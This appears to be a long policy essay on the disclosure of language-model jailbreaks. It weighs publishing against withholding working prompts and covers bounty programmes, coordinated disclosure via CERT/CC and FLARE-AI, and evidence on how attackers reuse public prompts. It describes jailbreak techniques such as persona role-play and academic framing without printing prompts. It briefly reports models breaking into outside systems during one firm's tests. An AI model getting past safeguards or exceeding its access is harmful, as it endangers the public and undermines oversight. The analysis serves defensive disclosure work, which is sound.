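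Software fixes are also less complete than the objection suggests. A fix protects only the people who install it, so some vendors ask researchers to wait before publishing details even after a fix is released. And sqlmap is public even though SQL injection persists as a type of attack. The comparison is limited, however, because website owners can reliably prevent SQL injection by keeping database commands separate from what visitors type, and language models have no such separation.

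A third reply is that publication helps developers with the only repair available, more training. Chao and colleagues expect developers to fine-tune models on the prompts in their archive, and a large collection could teach a model to resist a whole family of attacks instead of one wording. They privately sent their prompts and results to leading AI companies before publishing the archive. For open-weight models, though, the training can only improve the next version.

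These replies are good reasons to tell the public which models fail, how badly and against what types of attack, but weaker reasons to publish the working prompts. A company deciding whether to let an agent make payments needs to know that jailbreaks succeed, but it can usually decide without the exact wording. Publishing a prompt that should have been withheld also does more harm when nobody can patch the weakness, because attackers may be able to use the prompt for years.

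Attack programs can become more dangerous after their release. Happe and Cito built a hacking tool called Cochise, and its success rate rose 16- to 25-fold with the more capable language models that appeared from about November 2025. Anyone who had downloaded such a tool earlier could get a similar improvement by switching models, and its makers could not prevent it. Developers also cannot always warn a vendor in advance. A conventional exploit targets one product with one vendor, but an agent can attack whatever its user chooses, so Happe and colleagues consider coordinated disclosure practically infeasible for these tools.

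Happe and Cito have since become more cautious. In 2025 they leaned towards openness and ended their paper with the sentence "Open security tooling ultimately enhances collective cybersecurity." A year later, writing with Wachter, they judged that AI hacking agents favour attackers in the short term. They still support open-weight models in general, because defenders can use and inspect them. But they now recommend that researchers who develop attacks and defences together put the attack components behind access controls. They also recommend that developers keep models with offensive hacking abilities closed and verify who their customers are.

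## The case for withholding working prompts and code

Researchers can report which models fail, how often, and against which kinds of attack without publishing anything a reader could paste into a chatbot. Supporters of withholding think this gives the public most of what it needs.

The argument predates ChatGPT. In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a text generator, but held back the larger versions for fear that people would use them to mass-produce fake news and reviews. Critics replied, using arguments from computer security, that malicious actors would build their own versions anyway and that defenders needed the tools to prepare. Two master's students at Brown University published a replica to show that holding GPT-2 back was futile. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, objected that these critics were applying rules made for software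 flaws without checking whether they suited AI.

Shevlane and Dafoe ask whether publishing a piece of research does more to help people cause harm or to help others prevent it. They leave out the other benefits of openness, such as scientific progress and outside scrutiny of AI companies, so finding that publication does more to help people cause harm doesn't settle whether to publish.

### What attackers gain

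Publication matters less if attackers would get the knowledge anyway, a factor Shevlane and Dafoe call "counterfactual possession". Attackers often would get adversarial prompts anyway, since hobbyists share them freely and, according to *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), most attack code is public too. But publication matters more for models that are hard to break. Few attackers could find a working prompt on their own for either of the two models that withstood FAR.AI's attacks in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*.

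Shevlane and Dafoe reject another common argument for publishing, that if one team doesn't publish, another soon will. If every team relies on this argument, the whole field publishes everything. They think researchers should ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. That works for research groups, which can agree on norms, but hobbyists like Pliny won't follow those norms, and anything hobbyists have already posted is available whatever researchers decide.

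Publication most helps attackers who have enough skill to use a finding but not enough to discover it themselves, which Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone". Ready-made code widens this zone to include "script kiddies", who run other people's tools with very little expertise. A working jailbreak does the same, because using it may only require copying and pasting, whereas someone who has only a description of the attack type must still write a prompt that works. This is the main reason to publish the description and withhold the prompt.

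How much a prompt helps also depends on what else the attacker needs. A phishing email is ready to send, but someone with instructions for a weapon still needs materials and practical skill. On this factor alone, a phishing prompt is more useful, though the weapon could do far more harm.

Even defensive research can help attackers. The team that built Grover, a model that writes fake news articles, also built a detector for them. When the team used the detector to filter Grover's articles, the ones that got through were harder to detect. Similarly, an attacker with a copy of a jailbreak filter could test prompts against it in private until one passed.

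### What defenders gain

Only the developer can repair a hosted model, and the developer may not need a public release to learn of a weakness. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that when the defenders are large technology companies, they are probably the most likely to discover the relevant insight themselves. OpenAI's long automated search for jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 is an example. Researchers can also send a prompt to the developer privately. A public warning that models can be jailbroken adds little, since everyone in the field knows it, although a warning about a particular model may still be news to its customers.

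There are also arguments for release. Small companies that build on somebody else's model have to defend against attacks too, but they don't have large red teams or access to private reports. Publication may also bring more people to work on defences.

Shevlane and Dafoe ask whether a solution exists, or whether the weakness is "baked into the fundamentals of the system". Both can be true of jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, but such a fix may block the reported prompt without removing the underlying weakness. Telling the developer is therefore worthwhile, but publishing the prompt afterwards still gives attackers a good starting point for variations.

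The last factor is how easily a fix spreads. The developer of a hosted model can protect all its users at once, but copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded stay as they are. A fix to a hosted model also covers only that model, and attacks that beat a strong model often work on others, as they did in Gray Swan's contest on hidden prompt injections. A researcher who waits for one company's fix before publishing may therefore still expose other developers' models.

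### Why software norms may not fit

Programmers can often write a patch for a software flaw within weeks. The patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to users. Attackers are also quite likely to find the same flaw themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe accept that these conditions make a reasonable case for publishing software flaws after warning the vendor.

They give examples where the conditions fail. In 2003, a computer security researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key to one of its doors. Locksmiths accused him of irresponsibility. The only complete remedy was to replace the whole master-key system, building by building. The imbalance is even greater with nuclear technology, because a design for a uranium centrifuge doesn't help anyone build a better bunker.

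Shevlane and Dafoe think that misuse of AI often exploits social habits that are hard to change. When they wrote, criminals had recently used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. The "vulnerability" was that people recognise one another by voice, which is too useful to give up. They tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will harm security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing computer security research does. They call their analysis preliminary, and they did not measure any of the factors in it.

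Shevlane and Dafoe's examples involve people using AI against society, whereas a jailbreak attacks a product that a company controls, which makes it somewhat more like a software flaw. The argument about social habits still applies to the consequences of a jailbreak, since a software patch can't make people less likely to believe a convincing phishing email. For the jailbreak itself, the better reason to depart from software norms is that the underlying weakness remains after each fix.

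Shevlane and Dafoe also stress that researchers can choose how much to publish, from basic results up to code and easy-to-use tools. Code matters most to less capable attackers, because capable ones could rebuild it from the paper. But *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) presents a system that turns published descriptions of jailbreaks into runnable programs, and the paper acknowledges in its impact statement that this may lower the barrier to misuse. A team that withholds its code but describes its method in full can therefore expect less protection than in 2020, and would have to leave details out of the paper to get more.

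### A head start for defenders

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) uses game theory to study when an AI developer should release a model that is good at finding software flaws. Although it is about releasing models rather than prompts, its reasoning helps to show when delay protects people.

In their game, the developer chooses whether to release the new model publicly at once, give it to defenders some number of weeks before everyone else, or embargo it so that nobody gets it. A defender and an attacker then race over the same flaws. The attacker has to find a flaw and write an exploit, while the defender has to find the flaw and then write, test and ship a patch, which users take about nine weeks to install. Each step has a probability κ of succeeding in a given week, so it takes 1/κ weeks on average. The value of κ depends on the model in use.

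In the paper's estimates for two Anthropic models, whether the exploit or the patch tends to come first depends on which model the attacker has. If both sides have the newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, the attacker needs on average 1/0.31 + 1/0.26, or about 7 weeks, to produce an exploit. The defender needs 1/0.31 + 1/0.31 + 1/0.37, or about 9 weeks, plus another week to ship the patch, so the exploit usually comes first. If the attacker has only the older model, Claude Opus 4.6, the exploit takes 1/0.22 + 1/0.14, or about 12 weeks, and the patch tends to come first.

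The full game also lets the attacker work backwards from a shipped patch to find the flaw. Upgrading both sides from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview raised the frequency of attacks from 0.27 to 0.34 but left the defender's losses almost unchanged. A 24-week head start with Mythos Preview brought the frequency back to 0.27 and was better for the developer than either public release or an embargo. Landolt and colleagues then varied their estimates at random for four successive pairs of models. A head start of some length was the best choice in 80% to 95% of the runs, depending on the pair.

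The 24 weeks shouldn't be taken as a recommended schedule. The probabilities are estimates that GPT-5.1 generated while simulating five security experts reading benchmark results. Landolt and colleagues had no data on what delay costs a developer, so they tried a range of values and picked one for the main result. With one flaw instead of two, the best head start was 12 weeks. The game also assumes that defenders can see exactly how far the attacker has got, and that attackers can't get the new model early.

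For jailbreaks, the nearest equivalent of the head start is telling the developer before the public. The embargo did worse in the game because it also left defenders without the better model, and a researcher who tells nobody about a jailbreak likewise gives up the chance of a repair. But a head start helps only if the defender can release a fix by the end of it. If no patch is possible, the same reasoning favours keeping the material from attackers for as long as possible, and the only argument for ever releasing it is the drawbacks of delay.

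### What MLCommons published and withheld

MLCommons had to decide what to publish from its benchmark of open-weight models, whose developers can't repair the copies already in use. Maple and colleagues treated every decision to publish as irreversible, and judged the material by the worst harm that could realistically follow rather than the harm they expected in a typical case. A team can't take back a prompt once it is published. If it withholds too much, it can publish more later, though other researchers have to work without the material in the meantime.

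| Published | Kept for authorised reviewers |
|---|---|
| Each model's name, overall grade and Resilience Gap | Each model's results by kind of harm and by category of attack |
| Results by kind of harm and by category of attack, averaged over all models | Which attacks the team used, and on which seeds |
| The classification of attack types | Rewritten prompts and the code that produced them |
| The judge's stages, scoring rules and error rates | The judge's component models, instructions and thresholds |

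The seeds and attacks all come from public sources, so a determined reader could build something similar, but would have to repeat the team's search for the settings that worked best. MLCommons also wanted to stop developers from training models specifically to pass its test.

For each kind of harm, Maple and colleagues considered how severe, widespread and reversible the damage could be, and whether the content had any lawful use. They also considered how sophisticated the likely attackers were and whether those attackers were short of information or of materials. They scrutinized weapons and child sexual exploitation most closely, with different outcomes.

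The worst outcomes from weapons are catastrophic and hard to contain, and a lack of specialised knowledge helps hold attackers back. MLCommons therefore expects never to publish anything about weapons more detailed than an average over all the models.

Although child sexual exploitation is the one category whose content has no lawful purpose, child-safety experts advised that results for each model would help organisations that respond to this abuse. MLCommons expects to publish these results in future, but it has adopted a member's suggestion that such sensitive results must come with margins of error. The current benchmark can't meet this condition. It has just 24 seeds for each kind of harm, and its judge gives only yes-or-no verdicts, so a margin of error would reflect sampling error but not the judge's mistakes. MLCommons therefore withheld the breakdown by model for all eleven kinds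 of harm.

Other testers keep their prompts private but publish weapons results for each model. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* scores 54 models on how well their safeguards resist jailbreaks seeking help with chemical and biological weapons. It added Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon in November 2026. A single attempt had a 5.7% chance of breaking that model's safeguards for chemical weapons and a 6.2% chance for biological ones.

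A score like this could help an attacker decide which model to try, but it doesn't help with the jailbreak itself, and anyone can test an open-weight model themselves. The score is more useful to customers and regulators than to attackers. MLCommons' caution seems easier to justify for prompts than for scores. The worst-harm test tends to obscure this difference because it is based on how bad an outcome could be and leaves out how much a particular release would contribute to it.

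### What ADVERSA withheld

Owiredu-Ashley also withheld the prompts that had worked in ADVERSA, his small test of three commercial models, along with descriptions of two of the five harmful tasks. He explained that the successful approaches, such as presenting a request as academic research, were already well known, but that publishing the exact wording could help attackers without benefiting research much. Researchers can ask him for the full material. He did not notify Anthropic, Google or OpenAI before publishing, because he had found no new technical vulnerability.

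These two decisions are hard to reconcile. If the exact wording is useful enough to attackers to withhold, it would probably have been useful to the three companies too, and sending it would have taken very little effort. MLCommons also used only known attacks, yet it gave the developers 14 days' notice. But Owiredu-Ashley didn't show that any of his prompts worked across a wide range of requests. Under its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, Transluce, which evaluates AI systems, warns developers in advance about universal jailbreaks, but even that policy puts most weaknesses in safeguards in a separate category.

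The paper also lists the attacker model, trained on 10,724 examples, among the tools it releases. Although the model is an unreliable attacker, anyone with the hardware to run it could use it to write new prompts, which makes withholding the old ones less useful.

### Embarrassment and checking

Critics object that withholding spares developers embarrassment and prevents the public from checking researchers' claims. Pliny's way of publishing avoids both problems, because anyone can try the prompt and see the model fail.

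The first complaint is mostly wrong about the testers described here. Researchers can embarrass a developer by publishing a bad result under its name without releasing the prompt. Gray Swan publishes results this way for each model it measures. MLCommons named all eight models it tested, and its rules let developers decline only if a licence or terms of use prohibited benchmarking, which none did. The complaint is partly right about the missing breakdowns by model, because for now the average can conceal a model's terrible performance on weapons requests.

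The complaint that withheld material can't be checked is more serious. Maple and colleagues recommend keeping the full evidence (prompts, outputs, settings, scores and timestamps) in secure storage, where authorised auditors can examine it. The timestamps can also show who found a prompt first, so researchers can get credit without publishing it. MLCommons keeps such records, but the only review it describes so far was of the attack code, by a member organisation rather than an outsider.

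That leaves at least one important question open: why the judge raised so many more false alarms in its accuracy check than it can have raised in the benchmark itself. Somebody with the responses could find out by labelling a sample of them. Readers of the published report can only guess, as they can about any errors in the attack code or the choice of seeds that the reviewers missed.

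## The case for controlled access and coordinated disclosure

Some researchers want to share working jailbreaks only with people who can use them for defence. They would first send a prompt to the developer of the affected model, let vetted researchers study it, and publish it later or only in part.

This middle position limits who may hold the material and when it may be released. Controlled access can last indefinitely, but coordinated disclosure normally ends with publication, as it does at Project Zero. Supporters agree that developers should be told about a prompt first, but disagree about whether the prompt itself should ever become public.

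### Gated datasets

The simplest form of controlled access is a gate on a download page. SORRY-Bench, a benchmark that tests whether models refuse unsafe requests, has one for its dataset, as does JailbreakQR. Such a gate keeps out casual visitors and may give the owner a list of names, but it can involve very little vetting, as JailbreakQR's form shows.

Mozilla's 0DIN pays people for reporting flaws in AI models. Its customers can read the reports hundreds of days before the public, which gives them time to protect their own products. 0DIN's *Public Disclosures* lists 92 public reports and counts another 795 as hidden. But customers don't necessarily have good intentions, so the safety of the arrangement depends on how carefully 0DIN screens them.

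Another option is to publish part of a collection. As Maple and colleagues describe, MLCommons divides the more than 24,000 prompts per language in its general safety benchmark, AILuminate, into a public practice set and a private test set. Outsiders can see what the test is like, and developers can't train their models on the test prompts. But AILuminate's prompts are mostly ordinary risky requests, and publishing half of a collection of working jailbreaks would still help attackers.

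Access controls can't stop people from reposting a file of prompts after they download it, or from merging it into a larger collection. A licence that forbids this is hard to enforce unless the owner can tell whose copy leaked. Owners can avoid the problem by keeping the prompts on their own computers and running tests for other people, as Gray Swan does. But that is more work for the owner, and researchers who never see the wording can't study why a prompt succeeds.

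### Trouble reporting a jailbreak

In an August 2026 essay, Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that researchers often can't complete even the first step of coordinated disclosure, telling the developer. Barton-Cooper works for the research non-profit MATS, and Gleave runs FAR.AI.

When Barton-Cooper found the universal jailbreak that produced guidance on a chemical weapon, he sent screenshots to the safety address that xAI's bounty programme gives for problems with its models, but received only an automated reply. One unanswered email doesn't show how xAI usually treats reports, but this one concerned about as serious a failure as a chatbot can have.

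Barton-Cooper and Gleave also tried Google's reporting tools. A user can give an answer a thumbs-down and label it unsafe, or fill in a form explaining why it is illegal in their country. Neither tool has a place to describe the method behind the answer, and Google warns on the form that it may take no action. Google has argued that disclosure programmes are a poor fit for jailbreaks because fixing them takes long-term work across several disciplines. The essay disputes this, since some defences can block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. The tests of GPT-5.6 suggest that both sides are partly right, since fixing particular jailbreaks did not rule out similar ones.

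The essay suggests that companies may also fear lawsuits. A written record of a dangerous jailbreak could help a plaintiff prove that the developer was negligent, so a company might prefer not to acknowledge the report. This motive is plausible, but the essay offers no case in which a company ignored a report for this reason.

Researchers who do find a way in usually have to sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA). Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that some secrecy is necessary while a jailbreak still works, but they object that these agreements have no end date and don't make clear whether a researcher may warn a second company whose model has the same weakness. Researchers can therefore stay silent indefinitely or, as many do, post the jailbreak on X without telling the company. The essay quotes Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, asking why anyone would sign an NDA "for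 the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them".

Developers also grade the severity of reported jailbreaks themselves, often by unpublished rules. They have a reason to grade low, because they like to advertise that their models survived outside testing. Gleave writes that companies dispute the severity ratings of even an established tester like FAR.AI and set their own timetables for repairs. The incentive he describes is real, although he has an interest in the matter because outside testers would gain influence under the reforms he proposes.

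### What the companies' programmes allow

Anthropic and OpenAI both pay for universal jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* offers up to $35,000 for a new one that gets detailed answers to a set of harmful biology questions. Accepted applicants get free access to Anthropic's latest protected model so that they can attack it. In *OpenAI Bio Bug Bounty*, OpenAI (2026) turned a temporary contest into a permanent private programme and doubled the reward to $50,000. The contest, described in *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program*, required a single prompt that would get answers to all five of the company's biology questions in a fresh chat without triggering moderation.

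Barton-Cooper and Gleave say these programmes cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but the companies' pages mention only biology. A jailbreak that produced instructions for a nerve agent but failed on the biology questions would not qualify for either reward.

The secrecy terms are as strict as the essay says. Participants in Anthropic's programme may reveal that it exists and that they belong to it, but they need Anthropic's consent to describe any jailbreak, even one it has already fixed. Anthropic may share or publish their submissions indefinitely. OpenAI's NDA covers "All prompts, completions, findings, and communications".

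Researchers who won't sign can still report jailbreaks to Anthropic, so the essay goes too far in saying that a researcher outside the paid programme has nowhere to go. Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting*, a help page that was online in January 2026, links to a form for reporting universal jailbreaks related to biological threats. The May 2026 rules of Anthropic's public security bounty exclude jailbreaks but give an email address for reporting them. However, the help page doesn't mention payment or a reply. Anthropic promises to acknowledge security bounty reports within three business days, but it is unclear whether this applies to jailbreaks sent to the separate address.

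Anthropic is more open about cyberattacks. When it restored Claude Fable 5 after a government-ordered suspension, it opened a programme for reporting cyber jailbreaks of that model. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing an NDA, tell other affected developers, and publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. Anthropic doesn't pay for the reports. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute this openness to government pressure. Another possible reason is that security researchers already have customs for disclosing flaws and biologists mostly don't. The programme shows that a developer can accept reports of dangerous jailbreaks without demanding permanent silence.

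OpenAI's public safety bug bounty, announced in *Introducing the OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty program* (OpenAI, 2026), accepts prompt injections that hijack a user's agent at least half the time. It excludes jailbreaks, with possible exceptions for flaws that lead directly to harm and have a clear, separate fix. Google divides prompt attacks in a similar way. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google's bounty covers three of the four categories the company defines and sends harmful content to other channels.

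The table combines these terms with what Barton-Cooper and Gleave report about Anthropic's cyber programme, SpaceXAI and Meta.

| Programme | Jailbreaks covered | How to report | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, biology bounty | Universal, for biological threats | Apply, then sign an NDA | With Anthropic's consent, even after a fix |
| Anthropic, Fable 5 programme | Cyberattacks | Open to anyone | After agreeing the timing |
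| OpenAI, biology bounty | Universal, for biological threats | Apply, then sign an NDA | None, as the NDA covers all findings |
| OpenAI, public safety bounty | Occasional exceptions only | Apply through the programme | Not covered in the announcement |
| Google | Excluded | Feedback button or legal form | No terms for jailbreaks |
| SpaceXAI | Excluded | Safety email address | No terms for jailbreaks |
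| Meta | Excluded | No jailbreak channel reported | No terms for jailbreaks |

### A clearinghouse modelled on CERT/CC

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to make some changes immediately. NDAs should let researchers describe their work in general terms once the flaw is fixed or a set period has passed, and let them warn governments and other affected companies before then. Developers should publish their grading rules, let researchers appeal grades to an independent expert, and accept reports year-round. They should also make more use of their agreement to share information about jailbreaks through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. How much they share now isn't public.

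For the longer term, the essay proposes an independent clearinghouse. A researcher who found a prompt that worked on models from three companies would send it to the clearinghouse, which would check who she is and have specialists judge whether the models' answers are really dangerous. The clearinghouse would grade the jailbreak on a common scale, tell all three companies and the relevant governments at the same time, and give the companies a limited period to fix their models. Afterwards she could publish an account of her work under her own name and collect a reward funded by the companies. The clearinghouse would also publish figures on how many jailbreaks each model had, how severe they were and how long the fixes took.

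Even then, the NDA would still cover the full prompt and the harmful answers. The result would be closer to MLCommons' policy of publishing findings without prompts than to Project Zero's release of technical details.

The model for coordinated disclosure is the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University. Since 1988 it has taken reports of software flaws, arranged repairs among the affected vendors and published advisories once fixes were out. No single vendor can keep a flaw secret forever. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) describes what happened in a related case without such a coordinator. In late July 2026 the testing company Irregular told Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that their models had broken into outside systems during its tests. Irregular considered this a single issue, but the companies disclosed it separately,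 and Google came last.

CERT/CC has already handled jailbreaks, and its *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) warned of two that affected several companies' services. But a coordinator can't make a vendor agree that there is anything to fix. In a reply that CERT/CC published, one vendor concluded that a report described only a "traditional jailbreak attack" and not a flaw in the system's architecture.

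Reporting a jailbreak through experienced coordinators doesn't guarantee a lasting fix either. iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026) relays a complaint from a researcher who worked with CERT staff and found seven jailbreaks, two of which worked on Claude. He says Anthropic marked both as resolved, one later worked again with the same prompts, and the company didn't answer his messages about it. This is a second-hand account of one side of a dispute. A clearinghouse could settle such disputes by rerunning the prompts after each announced fix, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave don't list this among its tasks.

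### FLARE-AI

Part of this system exists in early form. FLARE-AI, released in July 2026, is a website for reporting a flaw in any general-purpose AI system to several organisations at once. Longpre and colleagues designed it after surveying twelve existing reporting systems and consulting 49 experts.

The survey confirms that reporting is confusing. Many AI researchers didn't know that reporting channels existed, and some who had found flaws in several companies' models asked the team where to send them. The forms had between 7 and 53 fields. Developers told the team that they need to know a model's exact version and whether the person reached it through a website, a programming interface or another company's product, but most forms collect only the model's name. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) estimates that filling in the forms to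 notify a dozen organisations could take a day or more.

Nine of the twelve systems allow public disclosure, and only three let people report anonymously. The nine include security programmes at Anthropic and Google that exclude jailbreaks, so jailbreak researchers have fewer options than the count suggests.

A FLARE-AI user first answers three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could use it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If the answer to the third is yes, the software directs the user to the proper authorities and ends the report, because possessing such material can be illegal. Otherwise the user fills in six required fields and any optional ones they choose, up to about 30 in all. The software suggests recipients based on the models named in the report, and the user chooses among them.

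CERT/CC is one possible recipient of these reports. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* explains that CERT/CC staff review each report and, if it is serious enough, arrange disclosure with the affected companies. They can also add the flaw to the public catalogue that security teams use to track software vulnerabilities.

The system was still a demonstration when it opened, and only a few organisations had agreed to receive reports from it. Security researchers had tried early versions on real flaws they had found, and the team fixed the problems that came up. There is no evidence yet that the system leads to more reports or quicker repairs.

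A single place for reporting jailbreaks would attract attackers. FLARE-AI reduces this risk by storing no reports by default. But a report on a universal jailbreak may go to a dozen companies and agencies, each of which then holds a copy that could leak. Researchers could limit the damage from a leak by first sending everyone a description and giving the working prompt only to those who confirm they need it.

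### Legal protection for researchers

Researchers who look for jailbreaks usually break the developer's usage rules, so reporting a jailbreak means admitting to a violation. A safe harbour is a promise not to take legal action against people who test in good faith and report what they find. Before building FLARE-AI, Longpre and colleagues called for this protection and for disclosure rules that cover safety problems as well as security flaws. In return, researchers would accept duties such as not harming real users and giving the developer time to respond before publishing. In an article for Stanford University, Myers describes the team's plans for a Disclosure Coordination Center, a central body that would pass on reports.

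Anthropic's public security bounty has a safe harbour, but Anthropic alone decides who has acted in good faith. The bounty excludes jailbreaks, so someone who emails one to Anthropic's separate reporting address can't be sure the safe harbour covers them.

These promises also tend to cover only anti-hacking laws. disclose.io's *Policy Pulse* (2026), a bulletin on the rules for security research, reports that in July a US judge ordered a company to take down research it had already published on breaking into iPhones. The plaintiff relied on trade-secret and contract law, which standard safe harbours don't address. The case did not involve language models, but a jailbreak researcher who signs an NDA takes on the same kind of risk, because an NDA is a contract.

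Changes to the law may not help much either. The bulletin describes a British proposal for a legal defence that would cover about 300 of the country's 69,600 cybersecurity professionals. Those covered could scan internet-facing systems but would have to stop as soon as they found a weakness, without confirming it. Jailbreak testers can't work this way, because they can only find out whether a prompt succeeds by sending it and reading the answer.

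### Models that other people have copied

Coordinated disclosure assumes that somebody can identify everyone who needs a warning. This is fairly easy with a hosted model. The developer's fix also protects the companies that build products on the model, provided they use the fixed version. Under Anthropic's disclosure policy for its online systems, if other developers' models have the same weakness, the finder should report it to each company separately, which is tedious but possible.

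The original developer of an open-weight model may not know who has a copy. Others may have trained it further, renamed it and built it into their own products, some of which may share its weaknesses. FLARE-AI doesn't solve this problem, because Longpre and colleagues leave for future work any flaws that spread through retrained models.

A hosting site such as Hugging Face, which helped develop FLARE-AI, is in the best position to help because it could write to the owners of every model that its records trace back to the affected one. This would miss companies running private copies and owners who never recorded which model theirs was derived from. A public notice from CERT/CC would reach more of them, but attackers could read it too, so it would have to describe the weakness without giving the prompt.

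People who get the warning also have to act on it themselves, by adding a filter or switching to a newer version, and some won't. Supporters of coordinated disclosure therefore have little reason ever to publish a working prompt for a widely copied model, though they can still publish the warning.

### Checking claims without seeing the prompts

Controlled access makes it harder for outsiders to check what testers and developers say. MLCommons lets approved reviewers see the evidence, which is much better than letting nobody see it. But if the organisation under review chooses the reviewers, sceptics have reason to wonder whom it turned away.

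The bounty programmes are even weaker in this respect. If Anthropic says it has fixed a jailbreak and the researcher who found it disagrees, the NDA prevents the researcher from showing anyone the proof. The public therefore can't tell whether a developer is careful or closes reports too quickly.

A clearinghouse would help if it were independent of the companies that fund it. It could keep the prompts, rerun them and report which fixes still worked, so that readers would need to trust one body with no model to sell instead of each developer. It could also have a second group of reviewers, chosen by somebody else, regrade a random sample of its cases. Publishing how often the two groups agreed would reveal nothing useful to attackers.

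Totals alone would not be enough. For example, 0DIN's website shows that it has 795 hidden reports, but not how many describe jailbreaks that still work.

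## Whether attackers benefit from public prompts

People who favor withholding prompts assume that attackers gain from seeing them, while people who favor open release assume that attackers gain very little. Researchers call this gain uplift, meaning what an attacker can do with a jailbreak that they could not do with other available tools. Nobody has measured the uplift from public prompts. The evidence comes instead from studies of online communities and from people who monitor or interview attackers. There is much stronger evidence that attackers try jailbreaks than that the jailbreaks work or lead to harm.

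### Jailbreak sharing in 2023

The study by Shen and colleagues ended in December 2023 and tested models that are now long out of date, but it recorded in unusual detail how public jailbreaks spread. The team relied mostly on users' own labels to identify jailbreaks in its 14 sources. Three people then classified a random sample of 400 prompts and agreed almost perfectly on which were jailbreaks.

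To trace copying, the team compared the wording of all 1,405 jailbreaks and found 131 families of similar prompts. About nine in ten families had fewer than nine members. On average, two accounts shared each of these small families across two of the 14 sources over 42 days. The larger families averaged 24 accounts, seven sources and 208 days. Shen and colleagues think users kept copying and adapting the prompts that worked, while the others soon disappeared. The most active account posted 36 jailbreaks on three Discord servers in 250 days and quickly moved on from GPT-3.5 to newer models such as GPT-4 and Google's Bard.

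New jailbreaks usually appeared first on Reddit or Discord and reached the websites 23 days later on average. One family of jailbreaks took 142 days to get from Discord to Reddit, perhaps because its users had asked one another not to post it publicly, for fear of detection. They evidently expected developers to block the prompt once it became widely known. Publication is therefore a disadvantage for an attacker who already has a working jailbreak.

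People could copy a public prompt that worked. Shen and colleagues tested 55 jailbreaks, five from each of the 11 main families, on 390 questions that OpenAI's rules forbade its models to answer. GPT-3.5 answered 41% of the questions when asked directly, an average of 68.5% with a jailbreak, and 99.8% with the most effective one. Five of the prompts succeeded more than 95% of the time on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the oldest of these had been online for over 240 days. According to *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025), JailbreakChat helped visitors choose by listing the best-rated prompts first.

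In 2023, a public jailbreak could save a beginner a lot of trial and error. But GPT-4 wrote the study's test questions, and some were about topics such as legal advice and political lobbying. The study measured what the prompts could do and did not investigate whether anyone had used them to cause harm.

### Jailbreak communities since then

The forums are still busy. Ackles and Whitson report that one Reddit forum on jailbreaking Claude gets 37,000 visitors and 148 contributions a week, or 250 visitors for every contribution, so most visitors must be there to read. Nobody knows how many of them copy a prompt, or why.

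The public prompts that attackers find may not work very often. *PrompTrend* (2025) reports success rates of 2.8% for jailbreaks from Discord, 2.1% for those from Reddit and 1.3% for those from the code-sharing site GitHub. It also reports that 42.9% of the jailbreaks first appeared on Discord. These success rates are far below those of 2023, but the two studies used different prompts and models, so the drop can't be used to measure progress. Averages also hide the few effective prompts, which votes and comments help users find.

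*Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (2025) found that jailbreak attempts were no more complex than ordinary conversations, even in communities devoted to jailbreaking. The models' replies also became less toxic over time. The study concludes that amateurs cannot get past a certain level of complexity, and that academic research may be the only source of new and complex jailbreaks. If so, the number of prompts already online is a weak justification for publishing a new academic one, which could be much better than anything amateurs have.

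This argument assumes that dangerous jailbreaks are complex, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that combinations of simple public techniques produced universal jailbreaks for some frontier models. Skilled attackers also have good reason to avoid any service where researchers can read their conversations, so the study may have missed the attackers who matter most.

### State-linked hackers

Google can link some Gemini accounts to known hacking groups and see their prompts. Google's *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (January 2025) covers government-backed groups from more than 20 countries. It describes "a handful of cases" in which attackers pasted in a publicly available jailbreak and added a short instruction of their own, such as a request for malware, but all of these attempts failed.

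One group used public prompts to ask Gemini for code. Gemini wrote a simple script to convert data from one format to another, but refused to write the same script in a second programming language. The group then tried a different public jailbreak to get a program for knocking websites offline, and gave up when Gemini refused again. The report's example of a public jailbreak links to Pliny's collection on GitHub, but Google doesn't say that any of these groups used it.

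The groups mostly made ordinary requests for help with research, translation and faulty code, without using a jailbreak. When Gemini refused a request, they usually reworded it or sent it again.

This is the most direct evidence on public prompts, and it supports the case for open release. But it covers only attackers Google had already identified, using one product, and Google has an interest in reporting that its safeguards worked. A group that failed on Gemini could have tried the same prompt on a weaker model, and Google would not have seen the result.

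Google's later reports describe attackers who made up their own stories. In November 2025, Google said some had posed as students or researchers to get restricted information. *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), from May, describes state-linked groups trying to jailbreak Gemini by giving it a persona. A false identity is easy to invent, so these attackers may not have needed a published prompt, although the general idea of role-play has been public since 2022.

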